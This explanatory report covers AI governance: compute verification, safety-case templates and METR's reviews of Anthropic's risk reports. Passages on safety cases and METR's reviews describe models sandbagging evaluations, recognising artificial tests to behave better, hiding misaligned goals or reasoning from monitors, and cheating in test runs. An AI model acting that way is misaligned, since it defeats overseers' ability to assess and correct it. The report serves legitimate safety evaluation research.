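| Re-running declared work | Needs a trusted cluster | Requires R&D |
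| Limits on connections | Minor changes to existing technology | Speculative inside chips; near-term as outside limits on cluster size |
| Location checks by the chip | At least two years if chips need better security | Near-term in software; requires R&D for strong protection |
| FlexHEG | One version under two years, then fitted to existing chips | Requires R&D |

They seem furthest apart on connections, partly because they rate different things. Ansari calls limits that a chipmaker designs into the chip "speculative", whereas Scher and Thiergart rate limits around groups of mostly existing chips. They disagree more substantially about recognizing training. Ansari expects a version that withstands evasion in the near term, but notes that nobody had tested this systematically. Kimpson's experiment gives some support for Ansari's optimism, though only for one chip and one small model.

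The estimates for hardware are easier to reconcile. Ansari cites a forecast that chipmakers will need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it will take another 4 years before enough chips have them, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Scher and Thiergart's estimate is shorter because it is for a device added to existing chips, which avoids the wait for a new generation.

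*Beyond Training* (2026), which applies Ansari's scale to running finished models, explains that "currently deployable" means only that a major provider already uses the underlying technology. The governance mechanism may still be incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident, and expect a combination of existing proposals to be technically sufficient for known sites, though their fallback is to cut the power if monitoring leaves doubts.

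### Who has the missing knowledge?

Neither these designs nor the experiments required a frontier model. Kimpson used a model with 168 million parameters, and Liu and Sharma used models with at most 2 billion. The most realistic workload in Kimpson and colleagues' power study used a single layer from Pythia-6.9B, an open model. Many of the open problems that Baker and colleagues list concern hardware, such as checking that a finished chip matches its published design, building tamper-proof enclosures and getting chipmakers to adopt secure designs.

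The power study also shows the difficulty of working without the hardware firms' help. Kimpson and colleagues found no published accuracy figure for the A100's energy counter, so they used a 5% tolerance from Nvidia's documentation for much older chips. The cluster they used didn't let them fix the clock speed, so they took its effect on energy use from the literature. Nvidia could probably have supplied the accuracy figure, and a more accommodating cluster operator could have let them measure the effect of clock speed.

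Verification researchers need records of how chips behave during real work, and frontier developers have them. Baker and colleagues list as an open problem predicting how efficiently a given AI job should run and how much power it should use. A small model on one chip is a poor guide to a run on 100,000 chips, especially one with reinforcement learning, which alternates between running the model and training it. Logs of power use and chip activity would help, and researchers could study them without access to the model. But developers have reason to be careful with these logs. Kimpson and colleagues cite experiments in which observers worked out details of a model's architecture from a chip's magnetic emissions, so even measurements taken from outside the chip can reveal some of the secrets that verification is supposed to protect.

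## What can a safety-case template settle before there is evidence?

Checking a developer's use of compute can show how large a training run was, but someone still has to decide whether the finished model is safe enough to release. A safety case sets out the reasons for that decision so that other people can examine them. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts and sketch an imaginary one:

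| Part | Purpose | In the sketch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Describes the system and the conditions under which the argument holds | A model trained with 10^26 operations, open through an API to anyone with a free account |
| Objective | Defines "safe enough" | Less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people |
| Arguments | Connect the evidence to the objective | The model lacks each of a list of dangerous capabilities |
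| Evidence | Supports the claims in the arguments | Test results, expert opinions, reports from outside testers |

The developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a board or a regulator decides. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the case convinces them otherwise, so missing evidence counts against release.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Regulators in energy, petrochemicals and transport had usually told companies which designs to use. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that following design rules didn't make a company think through how its own system might fail. In some countries, nuclear, petrochemical and rail operators now need a regulator to approve their safety case before they get a licence. Buhl and colleagues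 concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. Critics say that a bad safety case gives false assurance and is hard for reviewers to spot.

The sketch's objective is a rate of one in ten million per year. To demonstrate this from experience alone, with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 30 million years of operation without such an event. Any claim that a new AI model meets the objective therefore has to rest on an argument from much weaker evidence.

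### The cyber template

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), from GovAI and the UK's AI Safety Institute, show in *Safety case template for frontier AI* how a developer could argue that a model doesn't raise the risk of cyberattacks unacceptably because it isn't capable enough. They call this an inability argument, and it has to hold even if the model has no safeguards. A developer whose model is capable of harm would need to argue instead that its safeguards work (control) or that the model won't use its abilities to do harm (trustworthiness).

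The template starts with a broad claim and replaces it, step by step, with narrower ones until each is specific enough for a test or a document to support. Some steps divide a claim into parts. Others replace something that can't be measured, such as the ability to attack a power station, with something that can, such as a score on hacking puzzles. Each step needs a further claim that the narrower claims are enough to support the broader one, for instance that the puzzles resemble real attacks. Goemans and colleagues also list defeaters, reasons a claim might be false despite its evidence.

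The template's top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if deployed. It leaves out the similar branches that a complete safety case would have for biological and other weapons and for loss of control. Goemans and colleagues deliberately put no number on "unacceptable" because they thought nobody could reliably connect test results with a numerical risk threshold. SaferAI tried to make that connection a year later, and its results depended so much on who interpreted the scores that the caution looks justified.

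The next step divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones, a division that is complete by definition. Because nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has imagined, the developer instead supplies plans for how it will watch for novel attacks, when it will revise the safety case, and how it will take the model offline in an emergency. One defeater for this part of the argument is that a developer has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product.

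For conventional attacks, the template uses risk models, each consisting of a type of attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a person without technical training uses an AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, and becomes as effective as an apprentice in cybersecurity. Developers should test at least the easiest harmful scenarios, on the theory that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This theory is doubtful, because a model could be useless to a beginner who doesn't know what to ask and still save an expert weeks of work.

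The developer then needs tasks that stand in for real cyberattacks. Goemans and colleagues suggest capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises where the player must find a hidden string of characters in a system. One set tests finding vulnerabilities and another tests exploiting them. Each set has a threshold based on how well people of different skill levels do without the model. Under the template, if a non-expert working with the model still scores below an apprentice, that is evidence of inability.

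How the developer runs the test also matters. The developer might have a non-expert chat with the model, or have the model work through the challenges as an agent with little human help. An attacker with some technical skill could build such an agent, so a developer that tested only the chat version might miss the more dangerous use.

The scores appear only at the bottom, along with a claim that the testers got the best performance the model was capable of. That claim could be wrong because the testers used too few prompts, poor tools or no fine-tuning, or because the model underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging.

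### Which parts can outsiders fill in?

| Part of the template | Can an outsider fill it in before release? |
| --- | --- |
| Top claim | Yes, though how much risk is acceptable is a political question |
| Division into conventional and novel attacks | Yes, by reasoning |
| Plans for novel attacks | No. The developer has to make and carry out the plans |
| Risk models | Mostly. Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
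| Proxy tasks | Yes. Public collections such as Cybench exist |
| Thresholds | Yes, by testing people without the model |
| Evaluation settings | Mostly. The developer may have tools for its model that outsiders don't know about |
| Scores | No, unless the developer grants study access |
| Best possible performance | No. This takes a version without safeguards, and usually fine-tuning |

Outsiders can complete most of the rows but can't reach the conclusion. Publishing the model doesn't fully solve this, because the public version may refuse a hacking task it is able to do, and an inability argument has to show that the model can't do the task. If anyone can download the weights, outsiders can remove the refusals, fine-tune the model and get the scores themselves. By then it is too late to stop the release, but the result might still influence the next one.

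The thresholds are probably the most useful row for an outsider to work on, because setting them requires volunteers with known levels of skill but no AI model. Goemans and colleagues say that a lack of reliable data on how much models help people makes an inability argument less credible. The biology trial with 153 novices produced such data. It also bears on the choice of tasks, because written tests had overstated the danger. Understating it is worse for a safety case, because the developer would then release a model that fails the puzzles but can still help a real attacker.

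It also helps to settle the tasks and thresholds before anyone has seen the scores. One defeater in the template is that evaluators may prefer tasks the model does badly on, because their company wants to release it. An outsider who publishes the tasks and thresholds in advance makes this harder. It also becomes harder for a developer to move a threshold after a model has exceeded it and justify the change as a correction.

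Part of the template is out of date. In 2024 developers relied largely on inability arguments, and Goemans and colleagues chose one because it was the simplest kind. After the Hugging Face incident, it would be hard to argue that the OpenAI models involved couldn't help a beginner with hacking. The template can still be applied to such models, but it shows that the inability argument fails. Their developers need to argue from control or trustworthiness instead. The evidence for those arguments is about safeguards and behaviour inside the company, and it is harder for outsiders to get than a puzzle score.

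### Four claims at 95%

In the template, each claim is either true or false. Goemans and colleagues suggest that future versions give every claim a probability and use these to calculate the probability of the top-level claim. Even invented probabilities can show something about the argument's structure.

Suppose the conclusion needs four claims: the risk models include the easiest routes to harm, the tasks resemble real attacks, the thresholds are right, and the testers got the model's best performance. Suppose also that the developer is 95% confident of each, and that they are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true tells you nothing about the others. The probability that all four hold is:

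0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

A developer that is 95% sure of each of four independent claims should be only 81% sure of an argument that needs all of them. To be 95% sure of the whole argument, it would need 98.7% confidence in each claim. Four is also a low count, because the template has about ten bottom-level claims that aren't true by definition, even for one risk model, one set of tasks and one way of testing. If those ten claims were independent, 95% confidence in each would give 60% confidence in the whole.

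The four claims are probably not independent, because the same people often choose the risk models, the tasks and the thresholds. If they misunderstand how attackers work, they will probably get all three wrong together. When failures overlap like this, the probability that all four claims hold is higher than 81%, and it reaches 95% if the claims either all hold or all fail. However the claims are related, the probability is at least 80%, because four 5% chances of failure add up to at most 20%.

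Overconfidence shared across the claims is a bigger problem. If a team is generally overconfident and the true probability of each claim is 85%, the probability that all four hold falls to 52%, again assuming independence. A team can avoid that assumption by estimating how likely each claim is given that the earlier ones hold, as Carlsmith did for his six premises, but this doesn't correct overconfidence.

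The remaining 19% is the chance that at least one claim is false, not the chance of a disaster. A model can be harmless even if the argument for its safety is bad.

The structure also shows where more evidence would help. If three claims are each 99% likely and a fourth is 70% likely, their combined probability is 68%. Making the three strong claims certain raises it only to 70%, while improving the weak one to 90% raises it to 87%. People outside the developer can do this calculation with any probabilities the developer publishes and see which claim to test next. They usually can't supply the probabilities themselves, at least not for the claims near the bottom of the structure.

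### The objection from safety engineers

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safety and law at York, think AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. Their main complaint is that the safety case starts too late. In other industries, engineers begin it when they begin designing the system and revise it until the system is taken out of service. In most of the AI literature, a developer finishes a model, tests it, and then argues that it is safe to release because the tests found nothing bad. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and the fact that it didn't crash during testing is only part of the case.

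They add that this undermines the reason for using safety cases. Advocates recommend them for AI because nuclear power and aviation have used them successfully. If AI developers leave out the practices that made safety cases useful there, that record no longer supports using them for AI. The result may be what engineers call "paper safety", a document written to approve a decision already made.

The criticism is fair to the cyber template, which covers only the decision to deploy a model. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this limit and expect safety cases to inform training decisions later. The criticism is less fair to Buhl and colleagues, who describe the safety case as a living document that a developer should start building during design and training. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that discussion but find it brief.

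They also object that the cyber template rests its claim about novel attacks directly on evidence, with no argument in between. This omission matters because a monitoring plan, a revision plan and an emergency plan don't by themselves show that the risk is acceptable. Someone has to argue that the developer would act on the plans in time, and the template has no place for that argument.

As an alternative, they give their own example, for a model that might deceive its developers or help people make weapons of mass destruction. For each danger, they list what the developer did about it during development, at deployment and afterwards. To limit help with weapons, for example, the developer would first check what the training data contains. It couldn't remove everything relevant from such a large collection, so it would train the model to refuse, and add further protections because refusal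 training is imperfect. It would then record the remaining risk, and a named person would decide whether to accept it.

Safety engineers also keep a hazard log, a running list of known dangers and the actions people have to take on each. A log might have helped OpenAI before the Hugging Face incident, when the managers handling the outage didn't know about the agents' message board, though the right manager would still have had to read it.

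If Feakins and colleagues are right, a template written by outsiders can do less than the table above suggests. Most of the evidence in their kind of safety case consists of decisions and records from inside the developer, such as which data it removed and which designs it rejected. Nobody can reconstruct these afterwards by testing the model. But an outsider can specify which records a developer should keep, which is most useful before training starts. Feakins and colleagues wrote their own example at a university, using published research as the evidence, so they seem to think outsiders can contribute something. They also warn against turning templates into fixed rules, since a safety case has to fit the particular system.

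### METR's first two reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's risk reports are structured much like safety cases, with a conclusion about risk, supporting claims, and evidence for each claim. METR has reviewed several of them with access to unpublished material. Readers can use these reviews to see which flaws an outsider could have found from the public text alone.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic rested its case on three claims: the model was unreliable at long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR saw the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to rule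 out a higher level of danger. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm and interviewed one employee who hadn't seen the company's answers.

METR agreed that the risk was very low. It accepted the first claim and mostly accepted the other two. METR could have raised some of its objections without special access. For example, Anthropic had cited the model's weakness against jailbreaks (prompts that get around its safeguards) as a sign that it was unreliable at complex tasks, but METR considered the two largely unrelated. Anthropic also hadn't made clear which tasks counted as complex.

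The checklist, on the other hand, uncovered a possible problem that no reader could have found. Researchers rely on a model's written reasoning to monitor its behavior, and this works less well if training has rewarded or punished what the model writes there. Anthropic first answered that the amount of such training had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

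METR still had to trust Anthropic on a lot, including its estimates of how much effective compute had grown between models. METR considered these estimates material to the argument but couldn't check them directly.

The second review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, followed in March 2026 and covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR saw five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, another draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It again agreed with the conclusion, this time that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But it was uncertain about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

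METR had two main objections. The first was that the model might have recognized that the scenarios in the alignment tests were artificial and behaved better because of it, which Anthropic hadn't analysed in depth. The second was that there was very little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. A careful reader of the public report could have raised both. METR's own tests of Opus 4.6 added to its doubts. It found 19 runs in which the model cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, although it hadn't checked the two models in the same way.

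The redacted passages had little influence on METR's conclusions. The answers to its questions mattered more, and they didn't all point in the same direction:

- Anthropic had scanned its training environments for incentives to seek power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of them, but that people had done a basic check of those.
- Anthropic had published a worrying score on a test of whether the model could carry out hidden side tasks. It told METR that the experiment had flaws and that the true score was probably lower. METR worried slightly less about the model, and slightly more about undetected mistakes in the other experiments.
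- On another test, Anthropic had written only that it hadn't got the model's best performance. It confirmed to METR that the score was low, and METR dropped its objection.

A sentence or two in the public report could have dealt with the last of these.

METR also wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is sensible evidence for a reviewer to use, but Anthropic didn't have it when it decided to release the model. A safety case meant to inform a release can't rely on evidence from after it.

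### The survey of 16 employees

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, is more critical. It examines Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic reasoned that the model couldn't easily replace the company's entry-level researchers, and that the risk was therefore low in every field. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so they could no longer show what it couldn't do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead.

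The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. According to the model's system card, three participants first answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either had a different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

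METR rated its objections by severity, and the table lists them together with two that it dropped because it expected Anthropic to correct the text:

| Objection | METR's rating | Visible in public documents? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No argument that AI research would become dangerous before other fields | Significant | Yes |
| AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it | Significant | Yes |
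| People judge AI's effect on their own work badly | Significant | Yes, from METR's earlier published trial |
| The lowest available answer was "less than 50%" | Significant | No |
| One of the five never directly said that the threshold wasn't met | Significant, then dropped | No |
| Only 16 people answered | Minor | Yes |
| Anthropic contacted only those who gave worrying answers | Minor | Yes |
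| The survey's title and wording suggested the expected answer | Minor | No |
| The question said "modest" improvements, and the report left out the word | Minor, then dropped | No |

Anyone could therefore have raised three of the five significant objections. The second is a point of logic. If AI systems ran all the experiments and wrote all the code while people chose the direction, research wouldn't be fully automated. But it could still become much faster, and Anthropic's threat model is about rapid progress.

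METR's two criticisms that needed unpublished material were about the survey. One question made respondents who thought the chance was 1% tick the same box as those who thought it was 49%, so even unanimous answers couldn't establish that the risk was very low. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage. METR also considered it a miscount that Anthropic had counted someone who gave no direct answer as a "no".

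A template could have helped here before there was any evidence. Someone who had never seen Opus 4.6 could have written the requirement that a survey meant to show a very low probability must let people report one. Anthropic would then have had to defend the 50% box before sending out the survey, instead of hearing about it from METR afterwards. The corresponding requirement in the cyber template is the claim that the thresholds are adequate.

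METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. The evidence that convinced it was mostly public: its own tests of the model, and months of public use without credible reports that the model had substantially automated any dangerous field of research. METR also considered unpublished evidence, including an analysis of how Anthropic's staff used the model and examples of the model's mistakes, which it found meaningful but not sufficient evidence of lower risk. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. This is a real example of a sound conclusion with an inadequate argument, and METR needed very little unpublished information to recognize both.

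These reviews support only limited conclusions. Anthropic chose to take part, and it could have vetoed publication of the two 2026 reviews. METR wants to limit that right in future to removing sensitive details. It reports only one small change to the text of the March review and none to the May review. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 report but hadn't.

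### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI has begun to use the term too. Its November post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), says the company has introduced safety cases as one of several new processes and wants stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release.

This answers part of the York engineers' complaint, because the reviews start well before release. Some of the changes are also the kind of design decision the engineers had in mind. OpenAI now thinks frontier models should train without live internet access, and it has rebuilt its research systems to remove that access. An agent with no connection can't easily attack another company, regardless of its test scores.

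OpenAI describes using four layers of protection so that if one fails, the others can still prevent or limit the harm. Independence matters much more for this argument than for the four claims above. If each layer failed one time in ten, independently, all four would fail together once in 10,000 times. But if one time in a hundred a model is far more capable than the designers of every layer expected, and gets past all four, the chance of total failure is at least 1%, a hundred times higher. An outsider can point this out from the published description, but only tests inside OpenAI can show how often the layers fail together.

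OpenAI's leaders have since proposed something similar for the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from 1 December, describes a proposal by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability limit. The criteria for the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models do. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

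The limits would be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. A perplexity of eight means that the model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its models' progress on this measure, but the figures come from its internal code and nobody outside the company can verify them. Outsiders could draft the rest of such a rule, including the claims a developer must support at each limit, but they would depend on the developer to tell them when a model was about to reach one.

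## How well do forecasts from public data work?

A rule tied to a capability level is easier to prepare if its drafters know roughly when models will reach that level. Some preparations are slow. For example, security functions built into AI chips could take more than five years to spread through the world's data centers. Most people who try to forecast when models will reach a given level work outside the frontier developers and rely on published information.

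Forecasters working from public data use three main methods. Some take a measure of capability, estimate how fast it has grown and project that growth forward. Others ask a panel of experts for dates or probabilities and report the median answer. Scenario writers describe the next few years in detail, and readers can later check the description against events. The methods overlap, because panelists look at trend lines and scenario writers need numbers for their stories.

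### Trend lines, panels and scenarios

METR's time horizon is the best-known trend line. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced it, timed skilled people on a set of tasks and had AI agents try the same ones. It then fitted a curve for each model, relating the chance of success to how long a task takes people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. The paper found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

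People often misread time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and that an AI agent usually finishes such a task several times faster than a person. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average across tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were also new to each project. An employee who already knew the code would need less time, so a two-hour horizon corresponds to less than two hours of that employee's work.

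METR could take most of these measurements after release, as a paying customer, but it sometimes starts earlier with the developer's help. According to its *Progress Report* (2025), METR tested GPT-5 before release, and OpenAI's answers to a checklist of assumptions made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. METR also used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped it judge that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose. Someone who ran the same tasks later through the public API would get a score without those assurances.

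METR's coverage also has gaps. An evaluation takes at least a week or two, and in early September 2026 METR's tracker had no figure for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* chart takes its figures directly from METR, so it isn't an independent check on them.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Outsiders can calculate it for any released model with enough published scores, but only developers and people they give access to can do so for unreleased models.

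The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes AI forecasts, uses several inputs to forecast when a leading company would rather give up its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that their original method, which relied on METR's horizons, had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to the point being forecast, or whether any finite one does. They therefore added AI revenue and, as their preferred input, coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies.

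The uplift method extrapolates the quantity (uplift − 1), which is zero when AI doesn't help. Suppose engineers currently work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the target is 5 times, and the quantity doubles every six months. It has to grow from 0.5 to 4, which takes three doublings, or 18 months. If the current uplift is only 1.25, it takes four doublings, or 24 months. If the current uplift is 1.5 but the doubling time is a year, it takes three years. An outsider can easily do this arithmetic, but the current uplift and the doubling time depend on how people work inside a few companies.

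Panels don't need any particular data, since each member can use whatever they know, but their answers depend a lot on how the question is worded. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which language models drafted and researchers revised, discusses a large survey of AI researchers. The median respondent expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey from the year before. The median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Automating every job also requires companies to adopt the machines, but that seems unlikely to account for the 69-year gap. Sarma and colleagues report that framing the same question differently can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

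*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the best-known scenario. It follows a fictional company whose AI systems take over its coding and then the rest of its research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. It includes many numbers that readers can check, such as benchmark scores.

### From five hours to a working month

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated its time horizons with a larger set of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025, had the longest horizon, 320 minutes. Suppose a forecaster wants to know when a model will reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. That is 31.3 times as long as Opus 4.5's horizon, so the horizon has to double about five times.

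METR gave three doubling times, which differ in how far back the data go:

| Models included | Doubling time | Time to 167 hours | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | About 980 days | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | About 650 days | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | About 440 days | February 2027 |

All three dates come from one public table, but the earliest and latest are almost a year and a half apart. The table isn't enough to tell whether the recent speed-up is a lasting change or a lucky run of models, so the forecaster has to decide.

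The starting point is uncertain too. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, which gives a forecast of 490 to 770 days at a doubling time of 131 days. The forecast also depends on the choice of tasks. With its older, smaller set, METR had put the doubling time since 2023 at 165 days. At that rate, five doublings take about 820 days, nearly six months longer than with the new set, even though most of the tasks were the same. On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut adds about a third of a doubling to the forecast, or between one and two months.

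The first test of the extrapolation came two and a half months after Opus 4.5, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. The three trends predict about 7, 8 and 10 hours for that date. METR's estimate was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66, as Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The central estimate is above all three predictions, but the interval includes them, so the result gave little help in choosing between the trends.

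The interval was so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and it had measured human times for just 5 of those and used estimates for the other 26. In May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The forecaster's target of 167 hours is about ten times that, so METR's tasks couldn't have shown whether a model reached it that summer.

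More data from the same tasks changed METR's estimated doubling times only slightly. Poleg's *The Task Horizon* gives the later estimates, fitted to models up to April 2026, as about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023. Each is within a few percent of the corresponding January figure.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistician's reanalysis of METR's data, raises a different problem. It reports that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but that above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of length. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore took much less progress than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR puts the early versions of GPT-4 at about 3.5 minutes, so some of the growth since 2023 came from this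 easier range, and a forecaster shouldn't count on that part continuing.

But that stretch doesn't fully explain the recent speed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had a horizon of 320 minutes. That is 2.4 doublings, or one about every 113 days, all above 30 minutes. Two models are weak evidence for a trend, though. Fithian could do his analysis without access to any model because METR publishes its data.

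*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes new tests of public models that METR published in November 2026. The tests include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse at work that takes judgment. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

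Developers can train a model much more easily on tasks that a computer can score, such as coding and mathematics, than on tasks like choosing a research direction. A model might therefore reach 167 hours on the first kind of task while remaining bad at the second. The five doublings are a forecast about METR's tasks, so a forecaster needs a further argument to predict when AI can do a month of a researcher's job.

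### Compute and capability in the public record

A forecaster could estimate how capability depends on compute, then predict compute from spending and chip sales, instead of extrapolating capability over time. This would help if developers changed how fast they add compute. It requires models whose capability and compute are both known.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, checked how many there are. His audit is a preprint by a single author, without peer review, and covers 62 systems that he selected, up to 12 August 2026. He looked for an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon for each:

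| Systems | With a compute estimate | With a METR horizon | With both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 27 closed | 8 | 26 | 7 |
| 35 open-weight | 35 | 0 | 0 |

Anyone can fit a line to the seven data points, but the points are close together in time, and a smooth line wouldn't show whether compute, better algorithms or better data caused the growth.

The zero in the bottom row probably makes the record look worse than it is. According to its update log, METR has measured DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking, gpt-oss-120b and other models that anyone can download. It measured most or all of these with its older set of tasks, while Costa used only the newer measurements. Including the older ones could add several systems with both figures, though few were at the frontier.

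The missing compute estimates are a more serious problem, because they aren't missing at random. Companies choose whether to disclose compute, and 19 of the 27 closed systems lack an estimate, including every closed system from 2026 in the sample. The gaps are concentrated among recent closed models, which developers train in new ways, so the relationship fitted to the other systems may not hold for them. A forecaster whose data stopped before GPT-5 would have expected an improvement on GPT-4.5 to take more training compute, when it very likely took less.

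Costa also found that METR's current time-horizon program supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his record, or 73%. A mistake in METR's tasks or scoring could affect all 52, so they aren't independent evidence. The percentage is also somewhat inflated. METR reports a 50% and an 80% horizon for each of the 26 systems, which makes exactly 52, so Costa seems to have counted each system twice. Counting each once would give 26 of 45, or 58%, which is still a heavy dependence on one nonprofit.

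He then compared METR's old and new sets of tasks, using seven systems measured on both. On a logarithmic scale, the slope of the new horizons against the old was 1.2, with an interval from 1.02 to 1.39. If one model's horizon was twice another's on the old set, it was about 2.3 times as long on the new one. A forecaster who fitted one trend line to old and new measurements together could mistake some of that difference for faster progress. METR had avoided part of this problem by re-estimating the horizons of 14 models, and told readers that the trend depended on the mix of tasks.

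Costa notes that developers may have much denser records than the public does. Each developer could fill in the table he was looking for, at least for its own models. Outsiders can fill in part of the public version by running METR's kind of test on additional open models, whose compute they can estimate, but they can't do the same for the closed models of 2026.

### Forecasts that have come due

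Sarma and colleagues complain that the field has too few resolved forecasts to show whose methods work. Some forecasts have resolved, however, and their errors go in both directions.

*AI 2027* mostly predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the scenario's quantitative predictions with what happened. The scenario had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, but progress was surprisingly slow. The report expressed each result as a pace relative to the scenario, so 50% means that progress was half as fast as predicted. Grouping similar predictions gave an overall pace of 58–66%. The mean of the individual predictions was 75% and the median was 84%, but AI Futures Project considers these worse indicators.

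The choice matters if one uses the pace to correct the scenario's dates. In *AI 2027*, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence takes up 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or late 2027 to mid-2029, the dates given in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. At 84%, it would run from about May 2027 to July 2028. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* then moves its dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to account for an expected slowdown in the growth of compute and staff.

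One of the errors was in the starting point. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explained that it had set the uplift from AI in early 2025 too high because METR hadn't yet published a trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. Nobody had measured the uplift yet, so no developer was withholding the missing data.

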